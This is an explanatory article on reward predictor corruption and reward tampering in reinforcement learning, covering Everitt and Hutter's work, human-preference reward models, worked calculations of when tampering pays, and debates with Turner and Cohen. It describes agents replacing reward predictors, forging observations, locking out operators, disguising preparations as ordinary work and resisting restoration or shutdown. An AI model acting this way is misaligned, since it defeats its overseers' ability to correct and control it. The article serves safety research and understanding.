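# Reward predictor corruption: why a reward-maximising agent may replace its learned reward model with one that always returns the maximum

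## Reward predictors and what it means to corrupt one

Reward predictor corruption is a failure in which an AI agent modifies or replaces the program that computes its rewards. That program, the reward predictor, learns from people what they want and scores the agent's behaviour accordingly. An agent with access to the predictor can get a high score more easily by replacing it with a program that always returns the maximum than by behaving well.

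Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter named the problem in their technical report *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018). Everitt was then at DeepMind and the Australian National University, and Hutter was at the same university. The report won first place in the second round of the AI alignment prize, according to the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research in the field. The report introduces reward predictor corruption in only two sentences, but the setup around them contains nearly everything needed to understand it.

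### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent takes an action, such as a keystroke or a motor movement, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. The agent's policy is its rule for acting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al.) defines it as a mapping from the history so far (every past action and observation) to a probability for each possible next action. Training adjusts the policy.

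The agent adjusts its behaviour according to a reward signal, a number it receives at every step. In Everitt and Hutter's notation, this number lies between 0 and 1. A program called the reward function computes it. For chess, the program can check who won once the game ends. For a self-driving car, it might give reward on arrival and subtract some for accidents and traffic offences.

The agent's aim is a high total over the whole future, with later rewards counting for less:

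γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away is weighted at about 35%; when γ is closer to 1, the agent plans further ahead. Since no single reward exceeds 1, the total cannot exceed γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 in this example. An agent reaches that maximum by receiving a reward of 1 at every step. The sum includes only the rewards the agent receives, not the intended reward. The intended reward is what the agent would receive if its rewards perfectly reflected what the designers want.

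### Why people teach the reward

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward function would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. Demonstrating the task doesn't help when the robot's body is very different from a human's. A person could in principle score everything the agent does, but these agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so scoring it all would take too much human time.

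Their answer was to collect a small amount of human judgement, fit a reward function to it, and let the fitted function do the scoring. Three processes run side by side. The agent acts, and a standard algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the predicted reward. Meanwhile a person watches pairs of short clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better of the two. The third process fits the reward predictor to all the choices collected so far. The fit rests on an assumption about how people choose. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the predictor assigns to the two clips, then

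probability that the person prefers clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the two clips have equal total scores, each is equally likely to be chosen. If the first clip's total is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance of being chosen, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the predictor's scores so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the person answers at random one time in ten, because people still make mistakes when the difference between the clips is obvious.

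The method worked with surprisingly little data. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and with real human feedback the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. But the method needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

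Developers now train large language models in much the same way. A reward model, which is another name for a reward predictor, learns from judgements of sample answers and then scores new answers during training.

### One turn of the loop

Everitt and Hutter compared three sources of reward. In the first, designers write a reward function in advance and don't change it. In the second, a person gives rewards directly, for example by pressing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on a remote control. They imagine a household robot that takes its owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one each time the reward falls short of the maximum. The third, which they call the interactive setup, places a learned predictor between the person and the agent, so that the person can keep correcting the reward function while the agent runs.

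The interactive setup can be drawn as a causal graph, where an arrow from one item to another means that the first influences the second. One example is AItopia, a city where a program called AIgov manages the water, electricity, traffic and public funds. Residents use a web page to tell AIgov what they want.

1. The person sees something. The state of the world covers everything that is the case at that moment, and the person observes only part of it. An agent could doctor the view, for instance by slipping stories about its own good works into the person's Facebook feed.
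2. The person supplies data. What they have seen, together with what they actually care about, leads them to make a comparison, give a demonstration or click on a web page. An agent could work on the person, with drugs or planted memories in the authors' more colourful examples, or it could alter the data on the way.
3. The data trains the reward predictor. An agent could change the predictor itself, and this is the link at which reward predictor corruption happens.
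4. The predictor turns the agent's observations into a reward. It has no direct view of the world and judges by what the agent's sensors report. An agent could interfere with the sensors, or overwrite the reward after the predictor has computed it.
5. The agent acts, the state of the world changes, and the person sees something new.

The designers want the agent to gain reward only through the effect of its actions on the state of the world. Every other influence in the list is a way to gain reward that they did not intend.

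An appendix to the 2018 report puts the loop into equations, and these settle a question that the diagram leaves open. A reward predictor changes its scores all the time, because it learns. When does a change count as corruption? In simplified form, the two relevant equations are

rₜ = RPₜ(actions and observations so far | data so far)

RPₜ = C(RPₜ₋₁)

RPₜ is the predictor at step t, and C is what Everitt and Hutter call a corruption function, which depends on the current state and the agent's latest action. (The full version of the first equation also has a corruption function for the reward signal.) Normally, C leaves the predictor unchanged. New data enters only the first equation, after the vertical bar, so RP stands for the whole rule that turns data into scores. Learning gives this rule more data, which may change the scores widely without changing the rule, whereas corruption changes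 the rule itself.

The distinction between training a reward predictor and corrupting it is less clear when the predictor is a neural network. Training overwrites the same stored numbers that a tampering agent would overwrite, and a computer records both changes in the same way. A change counts as corruption if it came about by a route the designers did not intend.

Keeping the predictor as a separate module is practical because engineers can then pair it with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. Everitt and Hutter saw a drawback in having two separate learning programs, because the agent gains by outsmarting the predictor. They add that an agent able to improve itself would probably make itself more intelligent without improving the predictor.

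### Corruption of the predictor and its neighbours

In the 2018 wording, a reward-maximising agent "will be tempted to replace its reward predictor" with one that always outputs the highest possible reward. The term reward predictor corruption covers any inappropriate modification of the predictor by the agent, with outright replacement as the typical case. The examples come from an earlier discussion of fixed reward functions. In one, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update and installs a reward function that returns the maximum in every situation. If an agent replaces a reward predictor in this way, people can keep supplying comparisons, but they will have no effect.

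An agent can also set the reward signal directly, without changing the predictor. Everitt and Hutter describe an automated system administrator that notices a variable in the computer's memory that is perfectly correlated with its reward. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then starts encrypting the system so that nobody can lower it. Overwriting a signal affects the reward at one step, whereas changing the reward function can keep the reward high at every later step.

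With data corruption, the predictor works as designed but learns from bad data. AIgov discovers that it can submit as many preferences as it likes through the residents' web page. It approves all its own actions, including the act of approving them, until the predictor no longer reflects what the residents want. The result may look much like a replaced predictor, but the agent produced it through the training data.

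Corrupting observations means interfering with the input the predictor receives. For example, a surveillance agent rewarded for low crime could short-circuit its cameras so that the screens go black and show no crime. People can still teach the predictor to give black screens a low score, as long as their own channel to it is intact.

All of these differ from gaming, where the agent exploits errors in the predictor without altering anything. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong, using a program with access to the true game reward to make the comparisons in place of a person. When the program supplied comparisons only at the start of training, the predictor captured only part of the true reward. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Leike and colleagues reproduce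 a clearer case from work by Ibarz and others, who froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. On three Atari games, the predicted reward climbed while the actual game score plummeted.

Gaming the reward model needs a different fix from bypassing or rewriting it. Leike and colleagues observe that better data and a better model will in principle cure gaming, though they call it possibly the greatest weakness of the whole approach. An agent can still bypass or rewrite an accurate model. To prevent that, they suggest, designers may have to strengthen the software and hardware that run the model, as well as the feedback that trains it. They say an agent might interfere with the feedback, the observations, the reward model's code, or the machine register that holds the reward.

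Some tampering looks like gaming at first because the agent uses only ordinary inputs. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, mentions Super Mario environments with a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A sequence that redefines the score changes the reward function, and the paper classes it as tampering.

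### The later vocabulary

The first page of the 2018 report now has a note that a newer paper supersedes it, Everitt and Hutter's *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The newer paper dropped most of the old terms. It used "reward tampering" for everything an agent might do to the process that computes its reward, and treated gaming as a separate problem. It first divided tampering into interference with the reward function, with the feedback that trains it, and with its input. A 2021 revision merged the second into the first. Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna also published the work under the same title in a peer-reviewed journal.

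In the table, RF stands for reward function and TI for time-inconsistency, the tendency of an agent to abandon its plans when its reward function changes.

| 2018 report | 2019 paper | 2021 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function corruption; reward predictor corruption | Reward function tampering | Reward function tampering |
| Data corruption | Feedback tampering | Part of reward function tampering |
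| Observation corruption | RF-input tampering | RF-input tampering |
| Simulation optimisation (scoring predicted futures with the present reward function) | Current-RF optimisation | Current-RF optimisation |
| Self-corruption aware (planning for the effect of a changed reward function on later actions) | TI-aware | TI-considering |
| Self-corruption unaware (planning as if no such change will come) | TI-unaware | TI-ignoring |

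The merger of 1 and 2 in the table's upper rows has a reason behind it.

The revision distinguishes the intended reward function from the implemented one, which computes the rewards the agent actually receives. Both the user's corrections and the agent's tampering can change the implemented function over time. In this model, the agent can therefore tamper with the function either by corrupting the user's corrections or by rewriting the function itself.

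A small grid world in the revised paper shows how broad this definition is. The agent should gather diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards it for gathering rocks. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects the mistake. Other squares let the agent change the reward settings itself. Stepping on those squares counts as tampering, and so does walking around the user to avoid the correction, even though that leaves the reward function unchanged.

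This verdict depends on conditions that the designers wrote down beforehand. Everitt and Hutter concede that the standard mathematical description, with its states, actions and rewards, does not contain enough information to say whether tampering has occurred. Someone has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and which influences on it are legitimate. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah raised a similar worry about the 2018 report. He gave the example of a person who is more capable of intellectual work after a night's sleep. One could model the night as corrupting the person's policy, or model the policy as fixed, with tiredness as one of its inputs. The guarantees from the analysis depend on which model one picks.

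## Why a reward maximiser gains by replacing the predictor

A reward maximiser has an incentive to replace its predictor because of how it ranks possible futures. Everitt and Hutter model the agent as a planner that uses its beliefs about how its environment works to predict what each policy would lead to, then picks the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The expected total is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

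Everitt and Hutter call the discounted total "corruption indifferent" because it does not depend directly on what the agent did. Two histories with the same rewards have the same value, even if the agent worked for its rewards in one and rewrote the predictor in the other.

Theorem 22, in an appendix to their 2018 report, shows that in the interactive setup any history in which every reward equals 1 is optimal, because those rewards add up to the highest possible total. This holds even if the agent has interfered with any combination of its observations, the predictor, the training data, the people and its own policy.

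The theorem shows that tampering is among the best options, but not that it is better than honest work. If honest work also earned 1 at every step, the two would tie, and the agent would have no reason to tamper. The theorem also does not show that the agent can bring about a history in which every reward is 1.

Exact ties should be rare, though. An agent would learn nothing from a predictor that returned 1 for everything, so designers need to keep the reward for ordinary performance below the maximum. Many tasks also have no perfect outcome. For example, AIgov, the program that runs the imaginary city of AItopia, cannot please every resident at once.

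### When tampering is strictly better

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) prove a strict preference by adding assumptions. Wireheading is an older name for an agent seizing control of its own reward. The name comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of looking for food.

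In Africa and Ting's model, the reward depends on observations. Ordinary task actions affect the observations only by changing the state of the world, while a wireheading action changes the observations directly. They assume that

- the wireheading action gives an expected reward of 1 in every state;
- no task action gives an expected reward above some bound r, which is less than 1;
- the wireheading action is always available.

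Their Lemma 1 states that, in this case, wireheading now gives a strictly higher expected total than any task action now, assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards.

For the proof, Africa and Ting give the next reward full weight instead of multiplying it by the discount factor γ. This divides every total by γ and leaves the ranking unchanged. An agent that wireheads at every step collects

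1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

and no agent can collect more. An agent that starts with a task action gets at most r for it, and at most the maximum from the next step onwards, so its total is no higher than

r + γ/(1 − γ)

Since 1/(1 − γ) = 1 + γ/(1 − γ), wireheading's return is higher by at least 1 − r, which is positive.

The result doesn't depend on the discount factor, so it holds even for an agent that cares only about its next reward. This follows from the assumptions that manipulation raises reward immediately, carries no penalty and never fails. These assumptions fit a language model that grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward, because it can write nonsense and still give itself a 1. Africa and Ting went on to test this case.

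Replacing a predictor is usually harder because the agent may have to find the program, gain access to it and write a substitute. It receives little reward while doing this. Once the substitute is in place, every action receives a reward of 1, including work on the intended task. The agent therefore has to weigh the reward it loses during the replacement against the reward it would receive afterwards.

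### A worked example

Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step. Replacing the predictor takes three steps at reward 0 and then pays 1 for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, and the next reward again at full weight, the totals are

honest work: 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6

replacement: 0.9³/(1 − 0.9) = 7.29

Replacing the predictor earns more reward, but only because the agent looks far enough ahead. Both totals have the same denominator, so the total from replacement is higher when γ³ exceeds 0.6, which requires γ above about 0.843. An agent that added up only its next five rewards would get 3 from working and 2 from tampering, so it would keep working.

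The attempt might also fail. Suppose failure means a reward of 0 for ever, as it might if people caught the agent and switched it off. At a discount factor of 0.9, replacement has the higher expected return only if the chance of failure is below about 18%, since 82% of 7.29 is roughly 6. More patient agents will accept a higher chance of failure.

| Discount factor | Value of honest work | Value of a certain replacement | Chance of failure below which replacement wins |
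|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.56 | Replacement never wins |
| 0.9 | 6 | 7.29 | About 18% |
| 0.99 | 60 | 97.03 | About 38% |

In general, if honest work earns h per step, the replacement takes k steps without reward and the chance of failure is p, tampering wins when

(1 − p)γᵏ > h

Setting k and p to zero gives the situation in Lemma 1, where the agent gains by replacing the predictor whenever h is below 1. Designers could try to discourage replacement by making the predictor harder to reach, which raises k and p, making the agent more short-sighted, which lowers γ, or letting honest work earn more, which raises h. If honest work earned 0.95, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would leave the predictor alone, and one with a discount factor of 0.99 would replace it only if the chance of failure were below about 2%.

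The attempt can be worthwhile even if the replacement is temporary. At a discount factor of 0.9, the substitute has to run for at least eight steps before people restore the old predictor and the agent's reward returns to 0.6. A longer run yields more reward, so the agent also gains by stopping people from restoring the predictor.

The result of the worked example depends heavily on the cap of 1 on each reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, includes a grid world without such a cap. If the agent visits a certain tile, it can change its sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest number JavaScript handles safely, about 10¹⁶. If replacing the predictor in the worked example gave rewards that large, it would be the better choice at almost any discount factor and almost any risk of failure.

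### Why punishing tampering does not work

Everitt and Hutter argue that training the predictor to penalise tampering will not stop an agent that is good at corruption. Such an agent replaces the penalising reward function with one that gives high reward even though corruption has occurred. They are responding to a fairly common suggestion that people show the predictor examples of agents interfering with their rewards and label them all as terrible.

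The worked example already includes this punishment. The agent receives the lowest reward on a scale from 0 to 1 for three steps, and it still replaces the predictor. The old predictor can score the attempt only until it is replaced, so any low scores it would have given afterwards never reach the agent.

Designers could extend the reward scale below zero, so that the predictor can penalise attempts to replace it. In the example, a penalty of about 0.48 at each of the three steps would deter an agent with a discount factor of 0.9. A more patient agent would need a larger penalty, about 12.5 per step at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 132 at 0.999. The predictor also has to recognise the attempt while it is under way, which a capable agent can prevent by making its preparations look like ordinary work. An agent that completes the replacement in a single step might escape the penalty altogether,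 because in the equations of the 2018 report, the predictor in place after a step's corruption scores that step, and by then it is the substitute.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of accidents that machine learning might cause, proposes giving an agent negative reward for planning to replace its reward function, because designers cannot control the reward after the agent has replaced it. This requires designers to be able to read the agent's plans. The survey also warns that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop".

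Punishment may still help early in training, when the agent is too weak to finish replacing the predictor. Each failed attempt then reduces its reward, and the training algorithm makes further attempts less likely. An agent that learns from this to avoid touching the predictor may keep avoiding it, but one that learns to calculate which actions bring the most reward will favour replacing the predictor once it can succeed.

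### What a causal influence diagram can rule out

The 2021 revision of Everitt and Hutter's later paper analyses the incentive qualitatively, using causal influence diagrams, which extend the causal graphs of the 2018 report. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

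In the simplest diagram of a reward function that can change, two paths lead from an action to the next reward:

action → state of the world → reward

action → reward function → reward

Designers want the agent to use the upper path. The lower path represents tampering with the reward function, which includes replacing a learned predictor. Here, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. An agent can therefore have an instrumental goal to influence the reward function only if the reward function lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards.

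If no such path exists, the agent does not have the incentive, however intelligent it is. The diagrams are therefore useful for checking a proposed design, since removing the right arrow removes a whole class of incentives. But if the designers leave out a route by which the agent can reach the reward function, the diagram will wrongly show no incentive.

A path in the diagram doesn't prove that the agent has an instrumental goal. An arrow means only that one thing may depend on another, and the actual dependence may be zero. The diagram also leaves out the numbers in the worked example, so it is the same at a discount factor of 0.8, where the agent keeps working, as at 0.9, where it replaces the predictor. Everitt and Hutter therefore use the diagrams only to show that an instrumental goal is absent.

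### Turner's objection

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses its actions to receive reward. The main objection is that training with reward need not produce such an agent. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He argues that trained agents will generally not be reward optimisers.

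His argument starts from how reward works inside a training algorithm. It makes the decisions that preceded it more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. As the robot does this, its network processes things like where the rubbish is and how to grip it. Training strengthens those computations but not computations about the button, because none were involved. The robot may later work out that the button controls its training, but knowing this gives it no motive to press the button.

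The robot may even have a motive not to press the button. If it has come to care about clearing rubbish, it can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor. Turner suggests that people usually avoid seizing control of their own reward for the same reason.

One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that correlates with reward. For example, if an agent gets reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its environment, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. He also points to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly don't pursue it.

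Mathematical proofs show that certain learning algorithms end up with the policy that maximises reward, but Turner does not think they help predict what real agents will do. The proofs apply when the algorithm carries the value of a distant reward back to every state from which the agent could reach it. Real agents explore far less, and one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. A simple trial-and-error learner that has never replaced its predictor has never received the reward for doing so, so training has not strengthened that behaviour. Turner accepts that an early accident with the button could start the habit, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do.

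Turner's objection is narrower than its title suggests, because in a note added in 2023 he limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning in an explicit model of the world. He also makes an exception for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal of an agent that plans over every computable environment. He agrees that AIXI would kill its operators and seize control of its reward forever, but he doesn't believe that real training leads to anything like AIXI.

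Turner can therefore accept Theorem 22, since the agents in the 2018 report are planners like AIXI. The disagreement is over whether trained systems will come to resemble them. Everitt and Hutter expect agents to approach ideal Bayesian reasoning as they become more intelligent, though they warn against reading too much into Bayesian results for practical agents. Even if they are right, better reasoning does not determine an agent's goal, so an ideal planner could still aim to clear rubbish.

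People also dispute how many algorithms fall outside Turner's argument. A question on the forum LessWrong, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that predicts future rewards and searches for the actions that bring the most, and the worked example applies directly to such an agent.

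### How an agent could learn that reward itself is the goal

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a reason to expect tampering from agents that must learn what their goal is. The data such an agent learns from is ambiguous. When people send a high reward because something in the world has pleased them, the agent has to work out what pleased them. It may conclude that the sending of the reward did, and no observation can refute this.

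Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, an accurate measure of how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with either of two models:

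- In the distal model, the reward is the number on the box.
- In the proximal model, the reward is the number the camera sees.

Both models fit the past equally well, because the two numbers have always been the same. The agent can find out which model is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, and from then on the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees and make sure nobody ever interferes.

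Using a learned predictor doesn't remove the same ambiguity. The hypotheses "my reward measures what people want" and "my reward is whatever this program outputs" make identical predictions until someone tampers with the program. Letting people correct the reward doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Cohen considers a button that people press to mark a reward as false. The agent can account for the button with a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward is the number the camera sees unless someone has pressed it.

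The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen goes through one by one.

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands that information can be worth paying for.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments to tell the models apart are cheap compared with what the agent stands to gain.
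5. Its possible actions include some that would give it lasting control of its reward, which Cohen takes to mean control of the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Some of these assumptions fail for familiar systems. For a chess program, the idea that reward comes from winning is far simpler than the idea that reward comes from a computer on Earth that records wins, so the program would not try to test the second idea. A sufficiently short-sighted agent would not give up immediate reward to run experiments. Designers could also confine an agent so thoroughly that no action gives it lasting control.

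An ordinary Bayesian agent that is unsure which model of the world is true would try seizing its reward to find out. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that keeps a set of plausible models and judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. This agent doesn't seize its reward, because one of its models predicts that doing so would leave the operators dissatisfied and the reward low. This works only if the agent is pessimistic enough to keep that model in the set.

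Cohen does not expect an agent that does plan this way to tamper with its reward before it can secure it permanently. If it changed one memory cell, it would receive a high reward for a day before people shut it down, which corresponds to a chance of failure well above 18% in the worked example. It would get more reward by behaving well until it could make the change permanent. Good behaviour from a weak reward maximiser is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one would behave well.

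The published conclusion is cautious and bases the argument on ["a few assumptions"]. In a popular article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter went further, writing that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That claim depends heavily on the assumptions about whether the agent could control the world and defeat human opponents, because an agent could have a strong reason to replace its predictor and still be unable to stop people from switching it off.

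Cohen also replies to Turner in the interview. He describes an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another. It cannot know in advance what counts as success, so it has to take some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It can then gain by interfering with that observation. He doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person "without trying". He considers evolution a slow and crude optimiser that could not adapt people to sperm banks before they existed. A training algorithm can discard unsuccessful policies much faster, and it can test policies in imagined situations that have never occurred.

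The video game example is persuasive for agents that must discover their goal while they run, but less so for a system that gets its task in a written instruction and never sees a reward after training. Cohen responds that a chatbot might learn to pursue messages such as "perfect, that's great" and then interfere with the channel that delivers them. That would still be tampering, but with the chatbot's input rather than its reward predictor.

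### Replies from 2025 and 2026

By 2025, language models often exploited flaws in their tests, and some readers took this as proof that Turner had been wrong. He responded in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. A model that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to pass, but it has not tried to raise the reward signal for its own sake. Turner says that almost all the observed cases are gaming of this sort, and he cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model very rarely rewrote its own reward function.

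Turner did, however, withdraw his 2022 argument that an agent would acquire other goals before it learned what reward was. Language models read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking from the start. He now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He would consider this prediction wrong if a system trained in the standard way chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and did so by acting on the reward signal itself.

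Readers of the post disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that models such as OpenAI's o3 already try to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what people intended, and that stronger versions could be dangerous for similar reasons. Another pointed out that a deployed model normally has no reward signal to overwrite. A third replied that future systems might keep learning after deployment, and would then have a reward signal. Everitt and Hutter had this kind of system in mind, where a predictor keeps scoring the agent while it acts in the world.

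Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that does pursue its objective. They note that most known examples of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective. But they argue that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective that scores outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, and they give formal conditions for this. Using a learned predictor is supposed to keep the objective from being fixed, because people can keep correcting the predictor, but they lose that ability if the agent replaces it.

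An agent could also have reason to interfere with its predictor even if it didn't care about reward. In a footnote to Turner's 2022 essay, the researcher Quintin Pope remarks that an AI would probably want control of the reward button so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values. Africa and Ting raise a related worry that a model that understands its own situation might inflate its grades to influence whether its developers deploy it, even if the grades had no effect on its reward. Neither motive requires a predictor that always returns the maximum. An agent protecting its values would do better with a predictor that rewarded what it already did, which would also be harder to notice than a score stuck at 1.

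## How the problem resembles corruption of a fixed reward function, and where it differs

Everitt and Hutter call reward predictor corruption "largely analogous" to corruption of a fixed reward function. In both cases, a program turns the agent's observations into rewards, and the agent may be able to read and change that program. Both differ from having a person press reward buttons, because nobody can look up the rule in the person's head.

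A reward function is fixed if it doesn't change after the agent starts running, even if designers learned it from human data beforehand. It counts as a reward predictor only if it keeps learning while the agent acts.

With a learned reward predictor, any history with a reward of 1 at every step is optimal. Theorem 19 is the same result for fixed reward functions, and its proof is the same. A reward maximiser therefore has as much to gain from a predictor that always returns the maximum as from a fixed function that does. But a predictor's learning affects how easily the agent can obtain such a predictor and what people can do about it.

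### An agent that writes its own update

In the 2018 report's main example of a corrupted reward function, the agent writes its own wireless update, which gives it the maximum reward in every situation. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, as in the earlier worked example. Overwriting a single reward signal with a 1 gains the agent 0.4 once. Installing the update gains it 0.4 at every later step, for a discounted total of 4 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 40 at 0.99. The agent could get the same gain by overwriting the signal at every step, but it would need continual access to the signal. It needs access to the reward function only once, so more effort and risk can be worthwhile to get it.

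The function in this example isn't quite fixed, since the manufacturer could use the same wireless link to correct it. Everitt and Hutter list the example under feedback tampering in the 2021 revision of their later paper, but the agent ends up with the same constant function under either label.

### A short history of the fixed case

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner published the rat experiments that gave rise to the word "wireheading". The rats became addicted to pressing a button that stimulated their brains. Doctors later saw similar effects in people they treated with electrodes for mental illness. The rats resemble an agent that overwrites its reward signal, because each press rewarded them only once and they had to keep pressing. An agent that replaces its reward function doesn't have to keep repeating the change.

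By 2005, Hutter had discussed artificial agents that maximise reward by corrupting its source in the environment, according to Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*. Everitt and Hutter say Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem while designing an agent. His Gödel machine (2007) can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function. He designed it to evaluate possible futures with its current reward function, which is the origin of current-RF optimisation.

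In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) asked whether agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. They modelled their agents on AIXI and introduced a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit. In the version in LessWrong's wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent is offered more reward than it could get any other way, on the condition that it changes itself so that it can only ever take some default action. A utility-maximising agent accepts, but if the offer is false, it gets very little reward and has lost the ability to act. An agent that replaces its reward function gives up less, because it can still act and can defend the replacement.

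*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper by Ring and Orseau from the same year, moves the tampering from the agent's code to its inputs. Every observation passes through a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes observations on unchanged. The paper compares four agents.

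| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which arrives as part of each observation | Sets the reward to 1 and leaves the other information intact |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, as judged from its observations | Feeds itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a predictable series |
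| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Avoids constant use, since observations it writes itself teach it nothing about the world |

A reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and r the reward it expects per step if it leaves the box alone. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, or Pr + (1 − P) on average. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

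P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.6, this happens at about 71%.

Protecting the reward function does not solve this problem. Ring and Orseau remark that a Gödel machine would use the delusion box too, because an intact function still gives a high score to false observations. This is why Everitt and Hutter later treated corrupted observations separately from corrupted reward functions.

Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die. In their simplified case, the agent can turn only into a "simpleton" that always gives itself zero reward. Once the box is set to give a reward of 1, the agent's reward falls only if it loses its own code, so a reward maximiser does best by behaving like an agent whose only aim is to survive. They argue this for an agent that already knows its environment, and expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same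 way. An agent whose predictor always returns the maximum would be in a similar position, since its reward could fall only if somebody restored the old predictor or disabled the agent.

Also in 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed observation-utility maximisation, in which the agent applies a utility function to its whole history of actions and observations instead of adding up a reward signal. Such an agent gains nothing by overwriting the signal, but it can still gain by feeding itself false observations.

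### What continued learning changes

In an example from Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, a self-improving AI accidentally changes its reward function in a subtle but harmful way. The error stays in a fixed reward function, but a reward predictor may recover because people keep supplying data.

Suppose a change to a predictor trained on comparisons makes clips of idling score 3 points higher than clips of work. By the formula for human choices given earlier, the predictor gives about a 95% chance that a person will prefer idling. People keep choosing work, and training on each choice moves the scores back towards their old values. Continued training would correct even a network altered to give every clip the same score, because that network would predict even odds for choices that people make consistently.

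However, training on comparisons can't undo every partial change to the reward model. The predicted choices depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. Training would not correct this shift unless the designers rescaled the scores to a fixed average.

A more reliable way for the agent to keep its reward high is to install a predictor that ignores data altogether:

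RP(actions and observations | data) = 1, whatever the data

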